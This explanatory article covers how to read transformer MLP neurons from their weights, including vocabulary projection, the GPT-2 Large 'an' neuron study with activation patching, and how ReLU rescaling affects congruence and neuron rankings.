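# Interpreting transformer MLP neurons from their weights: scale symmetries, dot products and cosine similarity

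## What is an MLP neuron, and what can its weights tell us?

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It has two kinds of layers, stacked on top of each other. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feedforward layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) process each position separately. Each MLP layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron has its own weights, which are numbers learned during training that stay fixed when the model runs.

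Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model computes internally. One method is to read a single neuron's weights directly, by comparing them with the vectors that represent tokens or with each other. This takes little computation and no text, but it can mislead because many different sets of weights can define exactly the same model.

### The residual stream and its normalisation

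At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2 (2019), this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as "reading" from the stream through a linear projection and "writing" to it by adding a vector.

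Before an MLP layer reads the stream, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale. Older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean μ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. Many newer ones use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative. It skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned number, the gain g, and LayerNorm also adds a learned bias β (⊙ means multiplication entry by entry):

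LayerNorm(z) = g ⊙ (z − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(z) = g ⊙ z/RMS(z)

If we ignore gain and bias, a stream with only two entries, (1, 7), shows what each norm does. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1). Its root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4). A stream of (10, 70) produces the same two results, so the neuron's input depends on the stream's direction but not on its overall size.

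The gain multiplies the entries just before the neuron's weights do, so we can merge the gain into the weights and then set the gain to 1 without changing what the model computes. This is called folding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives it for LayerNorm, where the bias β is merged into the next layer's bias.

### One neuron

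Write x for the normalised residual stream. An MLP neuron has a vector of input weights w_in, a single number b (its bias) and a vector of output weights w_out. It adds the following vector to the stream:

f(w_in·x + b) w_out

The dot product of w_in with x, plus b, is the neuron's pre-activation. The activation function f turns this into the activation, and the neuron adds w_out multiplied by the activation to the stream. w_out is the same for every text. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons, plus one bias vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the number of neurons in a layer is typically four times the width of the stream. The 12-layer GPT-2 has this ratio, with 3,072 neurons per layer and about 36,000 in all. Each neuron has 768 input weights, one bias and 768 output weights, so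 1,537 numbers describe it completely.

Ferrando and colleagues give the usual reason for studying individual neurons rather than mixtures of them, which is that f acts on each neuron separately. Without f, one could rotate the layer's hidden values, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and leave the output unchanged, so no set of axes would be special. With f, such a rotation would generally change the output. This makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself, but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

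Three activation functions matter here. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, which multiplies the input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
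|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU give nearly the same output for large inputs of either sign. For negative inputs closer to zero, GELU and SiLU are slightly negative while ReLU is zero, so a GELU or SiLU neuron that is "off" can still add a small negative multiple of w_out. GPT-2 uses GELU. Many newer models, including Llama, have gated neurons, which use two input weight vectors and multiply their results together.

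### Dot product and cosine similarity

Nearly every interpretation of weights relies on comparing two vectors. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 for perpendicular vectors, and does not depend on length.

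The dot product and cosine similarity can rank the same vectors differently. Let w = (1, 0), and compare it with p = (2, 0) and q = (3, 4). The vector q has the larger dot product with w, 3 versus 2, because it is longer (length 5, versus 2 for p). But p has the higher cosine similarity, 1 versus 0.6, because it points in exactly the same direction as w. If w were (10, 0), both dot products would be ten times larger and both cosines would be unchanged.

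### Three ways to read the weights

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) sorts research on neurons by whether it concerns the input, the output or the relation between them. Interpretations based on weights alone can be sorted the same way.

Output-side readings ask which tokens a neuron makes more likely. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each token t in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector u_t. The result is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and scales them so that they add up to 1, which gives the probabilities. Suppose a neuron has activation a. With the last normalisation's fixed parts folded into u_t, the neuron directly contributes

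a (w_out·u_t) / s

to the logit of token t, where s is the number by which that normalisation divides. If a is 2, s is 1 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1, and the token's share before the final scaling grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The last step is thus nearly linear, except that s depends on the whole stream, including the neuron's own contribution. But s is the same for every token, so it cannot change the order of the neuron's effects on them. In vocabulary projection, a researcher computes w_out·u_t for every token in the vocabulary and sorts the results. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) takes the tokens at the top of the list as those the neuron promotes and the tokens at the bottom as those it suppresses. A negative activation reverses these effects.

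Researchers study a neuron's input weights, w_in, to learn what it detects. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers added, so apart from normalisation, the neuron's pre-activation is a sum with one term for each of these. Elhage and colleagues point out that the dot product of w_in with a token's embedding therefore gives how much that token, through the stream, raises or lowers the pre-activation. In deeper layers the embedding accounts for less of the stream, and researchers often compare input weights with unembedding vectors instead, as Avrahamy and colleagues do. In some models, such as Gemma 2, the embedding and unembedding vectors are identical, so the two comparisons are the same.

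The remaining option is to compare w_in with w_out. Both vectors have as many entries as the stream, so we can compare them without using any tokens. If w_out points the opposite way from w_in, the neuron responds to a direction in the stream and then subtracts that direction. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons with a very negative cosine similarity between the two vectors and suggested that these neurons may delete information, possibly only under certain conditions.

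All of this covers only direct effects. A neuron in an early layer writes a vector that every later layer may read and transform before the unembedding is applied. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that although the stream at a late layer is a sum of contributions, adding a vector early on changes the later contributions in non-linear ways. Additivity alone therefore proves little about an early neuron, and the note concludes that methods of this type must be validated by experiments. One such method, the "logit lens", applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions for models like BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The linear account holds without interference from later layers only for the last MLP layer.

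### Where the approach came from

Vocabulary projection of neurons grew out of research on what MLP layers do. These layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but for years most research focused on attention. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a memory. The input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, and the output weights are the value, which encodes a prediction of the next token.

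"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studies neurons' keys (their input weights) through the texts that activate them. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 neurons sampled from a 16-layer model. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The paper reads the values (the output weights) directly, by projecting them onto the vocabulary. It then checks whether a neuron's top token was the actual next token in the passage that activated it most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance for a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens. The result supports interpreting neurons from their output weights in the upper layers of that model, but gives next to no support for doing so in the lower ones.

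Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) focused on vocabulary projection in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, the dot product of w_out with the token's vector, and a dynamic coefficient, the activation. The static score depends only on the weights, so it can be studied without running the model. Annotators looked for a shared concept among the 30 top tokens of each sampled neuron. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top.

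Annotators can also find patterns in noise, so random vectors with matching statistics served as a baseline. In GPT-2, 37% of the neurons' top tokens fitted a concept, against 16% for the random vectors. In the model from the earlier paper, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The rates for real neurons are clearly above chance, at a little over twice the baseline, but many top tokens remain unexplained. Recognisable concepts appeared at all depths, unlike the agreement with next tokens. This is possible because a list of related words can look meaningful to a person even when the neuron has little direct influence on the next token. Stronger evidence came from an intervention in which turning up just ten selected neurons cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

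### Weights or texts

The main alternative is the method that the 2020 paper used for keys, which is to run the model on a large collection of texts, record the activations, and look at the passages where a neuron is most active. This shows what the neuron does in practice, but the answer can depend on the collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated one unit were questions about the meaning of songs when the texts came from Quora, descriptions of dated events when they came from Wikipedia, and something different again when they came from novels. Across four datasets, the annotated units showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. These units were entries of BERT's final hidden vector, not MLP neurons, but the method has no safeguard against the same problem in MLP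 neurons. Random directions also produced patterns about as often as real units did (82% against 80%).

Reading weights doesn't require choosing a dataset, and it covers every neuron equally, including those that a given collection of texts would hardly activate. It also takes little compute. Projecting a layer's output weights onto the vocabulary takes a single matrix multiplication, whereas Gerstner and Schütze ran a 7-billion-parameter model over 20 million tokens for their tool. But weights don't show how often a neuron is active, how strongly, or alongside which other neurons. For example, a neuron whose top tokens are all about food may almost never fire.

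### What belongs to the function

A second difficulty is that a single entry of a weight vector, such as the 300th, has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. (With RMSNorm, this is exact once the gain is folded into the weights.) Such a rotation may change every entry of w_in and w_out, but it preserves dot products, lengths and cosines, which is one good reason to base interpretations on them.

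Other changes, however, may alter the lengths of a neuron's weight vectors without altering the model's behaviour. Suppose someone doubles a neuron's w_in and b and halves its w_out. If the activation doubles as a result, the neuron still adds the same vector to the stream, so no test of the model's behaviour could reveal the edit. Dot products with w_in double and dot products with w_out halve, but cosine similarities stay the same. Someone who ranks neurons by how strongly they promote a token could therefore get a different ranking from the same model. To find the most influential neurons for a given text, Geva and colleagues multiplied the size of the activation by the length of the output weights. The edit leaves that product unchanged, but calculating it requires running the model. Anyone working from the weights alone has to decide which features of the vectors belong to the function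 the model computes and which depend only on how the weights express it.

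## How was a GPT-2 neuron that predicts "an" identified?

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, but a language model outputs one token at a time, so it has to output the article before the noun. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how GPT-2 does this during a 48-hour hackathon and published an extended write-up in 2023. The abstract of the original hackathon entry, which Neo posted as *We Discovered An Neuron*, reports that a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large is "largely responsible" for predicting "an".

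Miller and Neo examined this neuron both by running the model and by reading its weights, so it is a useful test case. Readers of their write-up also argued over whether the size of its output weights is meaningful.

### The prompt

GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, with 5,120 MLP neurons in each. Many of its tokens include the space before the word, so the token here is " an". Miller and Neo struggled to find a prompt for which GPT-2 ranked this token first. They gave up on the smallest version but eventually found a prompt that worked in GPT-2 Large: "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it preferred other continuations, such as "picked up".

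Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made the model favour " a" over " an". The prompts differ only in that word, so any difference in the model's activations must come from it. Neo explains in *All of Clement Neo's Comments + Replies* that this design lets researchers measure how much each part of the model affects the choice between the two articles.

Miller and Neo first used the logit lens to follow the difference between the two logits, logit(" an") − logit(" a"), from layer to layer. The difference moved towards " a" in the layers before layer 31, then jumped towards " an" after that layer's MLP. They guessed that the earlier layers mostly determine that an article comes next, and " a" is the more common one. The logit lens can be unreliable at intermediate layers, so the jump was a reason to examine layer 31 but didn't prove that this layer causes the prediction.

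### Patching a layer, then a neuron

Activation patching tests for causes by copying part of one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt (here "apple") and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("lemon") and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved clean value and let the later layers compute from there.

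Write LD for the logit difference between " an" and " a". The score for a patch is then

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it restored LD to its value on the apple prompt. Suppose LD is 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises LD on the lemon prompt to 0 scores 0.5, although the model then only rates " an" and " a" as equally likely. The score is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards " a".

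When Miller and Neo patched one MLP layer at a time, layers 0 and 31 had notably large effects. We can learn little about articles from the layer 0 result, because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda also note. Patching layer 31 recovered 49% of the difference.

They then patched the neurons of layer 31 one by one. Neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, so replacing one activation leaves the others in that layer unchanged. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than patching the whole layer did. The other 5,119 neurons therefore had almost no net effect on this pair of prompts, though some of their individual effects may have cancelled out.

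The authors weren't sure why layer 31 recovered only half when the logit lens made it look decisive. One possibility they raised is that a later layer, MLP 33, adds to " a" in the lemon run, and that patching layer 31 hardly changes this.

### What the patch does and doesn't establish

The experiment follows what later became standard advice. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by swapping in a similar word, which keeps the input close to normal text, rather than by adding random noise to its embeddings, as some researchers do. In their tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did. They also recommend the logit difference as the measure.

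Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, but testing whether it is necessary takes a patch in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". Patching in the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, even though the circuit can't work without the head, because that activation already reflects the head's output.

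The same holds for neuron 892. Its saved activation includes whatever earlier layers computed from "apple", so the 50% shows that much of the difference between the prompts can pass through this neuron, but not that the neuron itself determines which noun is coming. The patching results also suggested that attention in layer 26, five layers before the neuron, brings information about "apple" to the position of "picked".

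A neuron that scored zero in the sweep of layer 31 could still matter in combination with others. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when the output needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, although both are part of the mechanism. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such techniques to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which does not follow in such cases.

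Even so, in the judges' feedback on the hackathon entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called patching the main evidence he found convincing and the rest weaker. The entry had also flipped the sign of the neuron's activation, which Nanda thought was more likely to break the model than replacing the activation with its mean or with a value from another text. He suggested looking at the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and the longer write-up does so.

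### The neuron on ten million tokens

To see whether the neuron behaves the same way beyond this single pair of prompts, Miller and Neo first looked it up in Neuroscope, an online tool that shows, for each neuron, the 20 passages from a large dataset that activate it most. Neuron 892 was most active at tokens just before " an".

To look beyond the twenty extreme cases to ordinary activations, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text, cut into stretches of 1,024 tokens. They sorted the neuron's activations into bins of width 0.2 and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each bin. This share rose with the activation, with some noise, until it reached 100%. They report that " an" was almost always the top prediction above an activation of about 10.

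The patch shows that the neuron has a causal effect on the prediction, but only for one pair of prompts. The run extends the finding to general text but doesn't show causation, since the neuron could be active while other components produce the prediction.

GPT-2 Large ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times in this text, although the token occurred about 12,000 times. Miller and Neo say that the model systematically under-predicts " an", perhaps because smaller models fall back on the more frequent " a". The counts alone don't prove that it under-predicts " an". If a model gives " an" a probability of 20% and " a" 60% at many positions, both probabilities may match the tokens' actual frequencies there, even though " an" never ranks first.

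Later work does find such a bias in small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

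Hanna and Ameisen also help explain how a model can choose the article before the noun, which Miller and Neo had left partly open. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found units for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Switching these units off made "an" less likely where it was correct. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other units, so the planned-word units seem to act largely through intermediate units that promote "a" or "an". Neuron 892 could have a similar intermediate role in GPT-2, but experiments on Qwen can't establish that.

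### The output weights

The evidence so far doesn't show how neuron 892 affects the choice between " a" and " an". It could raise the logit for " an", lower the logit for " a", or write some other direction that a later neuron turns into a higher logit for " an". All three would raise the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits separately.

Miller and Neo then took the dot product of the neuron's output weights, w_out, with each token's unembedding vector (in GPT-2, also the token's embedding). They called this the neuron's congruence with the token. Neuron 892 had a much higher congruence with " an" than with tokens like " any" and " had". Only a few tokens in the whole vocabulary stood out, including "An", " An" and "an". This supports the simplest of the three explanations, that the neuron adds something close to the vector for " an" to the residual stream.

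They also made the reverse comparison, between the " an" token and all the neurons in the model. Neuron 892 had by far the highest value. A few others had fairly high values, and the model might use them when it predicts " an" with little contribution from neuron 892.

Like any reading of output weights, this covers only the neuron's direct effect, not its effects through the four layers after layer 31. Miller and Neo looked only briefly at the neuron's input. They found that the residual stream began to align with the neuron's input weights at about layer 16, and no single layer was mainly responsible. The alignment rose sharply after MLP 31, probably because the neuron writes a direction similar to the one it reads. One of the two researchers suggested that the neuron partly boosts a signal already present.

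### Searching for neurons by congruence

If congruence identifies what a neuron predicts, we should be able to find neurons that predict particular tokens without any prompts. Miller and Neo tried this in two ways. For each token, their first search took the most congruent neuron and measured how much its congruence exceeded that of the second most congruent neuron. A large gap was supposed to mean that the model relies on this one neuron to predict the token.

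One of the neurons the search found was neuron 1921 in layer 28, for " though". On the 10 million tokens, its activation matched predictions of " though" much less cleanly than neuron 892's matched predictions of " an". This was because neuron 1921 also promotes " however", and the test counted a failure whenever the neuron was active and " however" was the top prediction. The search had checked that no other neuron was as congruent with " though", but not that " though" was the only token the neuron promoted.

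The second search required both:

1. For each token, find the most congruent neuron.
2. For each neuron, find the most congruent token.
3. Keep only the pairs that appear in both lists.
4. For each pair, multiply the token's lead over the neuron's next-best token by the neuron's lead over the token's next-best neuron.
5. Rank the pairs by this product.

A made-up model with three neurons and three tokens shows the difference. The entries are congruences.

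| | " an" | " though" | " however" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first search selects neuron B with " though", because B leads the next neuron by 4, while A leads by only 3 for " an". In the second search, B scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, because " however" is close behind " though". Neuron A scores 3 × 4 = 12 and ranks first. Step 3 excludes neuron C, because its best token is " however" but the best neuron for " however" is B.

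In GPT-2 Large, the highest-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". Miller and Neo plotted the top five pairs as they had the " an" neuron, and in all five the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. One of the tokens was "an" without a leading space, which rarely starts a word and was paired with a different neuron from " an".

Five out of five is encouraging, but these are the most extreme pairs among some 50,000 tokens and 184,000 neurons. They show that very exclusive congruence can go along with prediction, not how often a typical high value does. Miller and Neo themselves wrote that they didn't know whether congruence measures how much a neuron predicts a token, and gave four reasons why it might not:

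- Several less congruent neurons may predict the token together.
- Attention heads may predict it.
- The neuron's activation may go along with higher logits for other tokens too, so that the token's probability doesn't rise.
- Later layers may write the opposite direction and cancel the neuron's effect.

A reader added that a less congruent neuron can contribute more than a highly congruent one if it is more active.

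### The dispute over size

The search also depends on the length of each neuron's output weight vector, w_out. Suppose neuron C's w_out were four times as long. Its row in the table would become 4, 8 and 12, and C would become the best neuron for both " though" and " however". Neuron B would no longer appear in any pair. The top pair would be C with " however", at 4 × 6.5 = 26, while A with " an" would fall to 4. If C's activation also shrank to a quarter, the model's outputs would stay the same, but the search would still return a different answer.

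A commenter on the write-up raised this problem in general terms. The scale of a neuron's output weights seemed fairly arbitrary to him, "since you can always scale the input instead", so he asked why one would use congruence rather than cosine similarity. He expected the result for the " an" neuron to hold with either measure because of the patching experiment.

One of the authors replied that cosine similarity could mislead. Suppose two equally active neurons have output weights that point exactly along the vector for " an", but one neuron's output weights are 100 times longer. Both have the same cosine similarity with that vector, yet the neuron with the longer weights has 100 times as much effect on the logit. He also didn't see what scaling the input could mean, because LayerNorm fixes the size of the MLP's input. The commenter explained that he meant the input weights, which one can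 scale up while scaling the output weights down.

Neo defended the dot product as the neuron's effect on the logits, but accepted that the input weights may matter if the scale of the output weights is a concern. He suggested a score that multiplies congruence by the average of the squared input weights. This score would still depend on scale. If the input weights double and the output weights halve, the average square is four times larger and the congruence half as large, so the score doubles.

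The commenter then gave a reason why the sizes may not be arbitrary in practice. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and for a given overall scale, the penalty is smallest when the neuron's two vectors have equal length. However, LayerNorm's gain can also change the scale, and he thought the penalty doesn't cover it. He also believed that GPT-2 uses GELU and not ReLU, in which case scaling the input weights up and the output weights down no longer leaves the function unchanged. The thread ended without agreement on how much each of these points matters.

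The patching result doesn't depend on how the dispute turns out. Overwriting the neuron's activation in the lemon run changes the residual stream by

(a_clean − a_corrupted) w_out

If a rescaling multiplies both activations by α and divides w_out by α, this change stays the same, and so do all later computations and the 50% result. A rescaling that alters the function produces a different model, and the experiment describes the original one. A rescaling that preserves the function would barely affect the results of the run over 10 million tokens. It would stretch the activation axis, so the threshold of 10 might become 20, but " an" would still be the top prediction at the same places in the text. The same rescaling would, however, change the congruences.

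### From neurons to attention heads

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, also used congruence to choose neurons, in order to study what attention heads do. This is hard to read directly from a head's output, but if the head activates a neuron that promotes a known token, the head's role is easier to describe. They scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. They called these next-token neurons.

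For each neuron, the researchers picked the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most, and cut words from the start of each prompt as long as at least 80% of the activation remained. They then took the dot product of every attention head's output with the neuron's input weights, and counted a head as active if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Scaling the input weights multiplies the dot products, their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which heads count as active. However, the length of a neuron's output weights does affect whether the neuron is included in the study.

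Some attention heads activated a neuron only in particular contexts. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head was active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not before the "as" of "such as". For a "number" neuron, one head responded to rankings ("number one") and another to identification numbers ("passport number").

The researchers had GPT-4 describe the contexts in which each head was active, then use the description to predict whether the head would be active on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. Scores were higher for next-token neurons than for random neurons from the same layers, and the difference was statistically significant, but a typical description had little predictive value. GPT-4 did worst with heads that respond to repeated phrases, because these phrases have no words or topic in common across prompts.

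To check for a causal effect, Neo and colleagues set individual heads' outputs to zero. In all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The drops were small, possibly because other heads respond to the same contexts or take over when one is missing.

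## Which changes of scale leave a ReLU neuron's function the same?

The commenter who questioned congruence assumed that one can scale a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down without changing the model. For a ReLU neuron, multiplying the input weights and dividing the output weights by any positive factor leaves the model exactly the same on every text.

### The derivation

ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every α above 0. If z is positive, both sides equal αz. Otherwise both are 0. Now multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by α, and divide its output weights by α. For any normalised residual stream x, the neuron adds

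ReLU(α w_in·x + α b) (w_out/α) = α ReLU(w_in·x + b) (w_out/α) = ReLU(w_in·x + b) w_out

The neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, so every later layer receives the same stream and the logits stay the same. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines the operation the same way, with the bias included.

Scaling w_in without scaling the bias b would move the point at which the neuron switches on. Suppose w_in·x is 3 and b is −1, so the activation is 2. Doubling only w_in gives 6 − 1 = 5, and with w_out halved the neuron adds 2.5 times the original w_out instead of 2 times. Doubling b as well gives 6 − 2 = 4, so with w_out halved the neuron still adds 2 times the original w_out.

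A negative α doesn't work either, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive. With α = −1, the neuron in this example would have a pre-activation of −2 and add nothing. Tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights preserves its function, but rescaling them doesn't. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that, under known conditions, sign flips and reordering neurons are the only changes that preserve a tanh network's function.

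Each neuron can have its own α, because the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron and the rescaling leaves each term unchanged. A ReLU model with the dimensions of the 12-layer GPT-2 would have 36,864 independent factors. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) tested this on a trained network with 20 ReLU neurons. Across 200 random sets of factors, the average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

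### Why LayerNorm doesn't prevent it

LayerNorm fixes the size of the MLP's input x, as one author objected in the discussion of the " an" neuron, but it doesn't counteract the rescaling of w_in. LayerNorm acts before the neuron's weights, so replacing w_in with αw_in leaves x the same and makes the dot product α times as large.

The next normalisation makes no difference either, because the neuron adds the same vector as before. This also holds for models that normalise the stream after adding the MLP's output, as in the feedforward formula in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025). *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of transformer weight matrices where scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the model's function exactly the same. The MLP's input and output matrices are one such pair if the activation function is ReLU.

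The equivalence holds for a finished model but not during further training. Multiplying a matrix by a factor divides its gradient by that factor, so an optimiser updates the two versions differently. Kim rescaled such pairs in a partly trained transformer of 124 million parameters and then resumed training. The loss was almost unchanged at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling.

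### Two neurons and one token

Suppose that, on some text, ReLU neuron A has a pre-activation of 2 and a congruence of 3 with a certain token, while ReLU neuron B has a pre-activation of 5 and a congruence of 2 with the same token. If the final normalisation divides by 1, A adds 6 to the token's logit and B adds 10. B contributes more on this text, although A has the higher congruence.

Suppose also that A's input weights have length 5, its bias is −1 and its output weights have length 6.

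| Neuron A | Original | α = 0.1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of w_in | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.1 | −10 |
| Pre-activation on this text | 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Length of w_out | 6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Congruence with the token | 3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the logit | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A's congruence is 15 times B's when α = 0.1 and less than a sixth of B's when α = 10, but the contributions stay at 6 and 10.

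### Which statistics survive

We can separate the part of the weights that matters to the function from the part that doesn't. Write |w| for the length of a vector w, and let d_in and d_out be w_in and w_out divided by their lengths, so that only their directions remain. Since |w_in| is positive, homogeneity lets us move it outside the ReLU:

ReLU(w_in·x + b) w_out = |w_in| |w_out| ReLU(d_in·x + b/|w_in|) d_out

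The right-hand side contains two directions, the product of the two lengths, and the bias relative to the length of the input weights. Rescaling changes none of these. It changes only the ratio of the two lengths, which, as Terin notes, can take any positive value. For a neuron with 1,537 weights and biases, this leaves 1,536 numbers that rescaling can't change.

| Statistic | Effect of rescaling by α |
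|---|---|
| Length of w_in, bias, peak activation | multiplied by α |
| Variance of the activation | multiplied by α² |
| Length of w_out, congruence with a token | divided by α |
| Cosine similarity of w_in or w_out with any fixed vector, or with each other | unchanged |
| b divided by the length of w_in | unchanged |
| Product of the lengths of w_in and w_out | unchanged |
| Activation times w_out, and so the contribution to a logit | unchanged |
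| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | unchanged |

Rescaling can change a statistic without changing the conclusions drawn from it. It divides all of a neuron's congruences by the same α, so the order of the tokens the neuron promotes stays the same, as does the order of the passages that activate it most. Rescaling is therefore not a problem for vocabulary projection of a single neuron, but it is for comparisons between neurons, because each neuron has its own factor.

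One remedy is to agree on a standard version of each neuron. Terin shows that setting α to the square root of |w_out|/|w_in| always makes the two lengths equal, provided neither is zero. For neuron A, α is about 1.10, which makes both lengths 5.48 and the congruence 2.74. Two researchers who started from differently scaled copies of a model would then get the same numbers. But equal lengths are still a convention, and a congruence of 2.74 is no closer to what A contributes on a given text than a congruence of 3 is.

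Rescaling also affects some measures of how flat the training loss is around a trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that measures based on the loss's second derivatives lost credibility because rescaling a ReLU network changes them without changing the network's function.

### A test on neuron rankings

Pruning methods rank neurons to decide which ones to remove. Variance-based pruning removes the neurons whose activations vary least across a set of inputs. It replaces each of them with its mean activation, a constant that one can merge into the next layer's bias. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, compares this with a score based on the error that the replacement causes. If a neuron's activation is a and its mean is ā, the replacement changes the output by (ā − a) w_out. The average squared length of this change is

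Var(a) |w_out|²

Rescaling multiplies the variance by α² and divides the squared length by α², so the score stays the same. Asiaee proves this and adds that variance alone is not invariant. One can put all neurons with non-zero variance in any order by variance by choosing each neuron's α independently.

Asiaee then measured the effect in two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-56, by rescaling each unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. Each method was used to select half of the units to keep, before and after the rescaling. The overlap is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in at least one, and is about a third for two random halves.

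| Method | Overlap, small network | Overlap, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance times squared output length | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Variance | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.356 |

Variance and weight magnitude did about as well as chance, even though the rescaling did not change the function the networks computed. They did only slightly better with a narrower range of factors, from 0.1 to 10.

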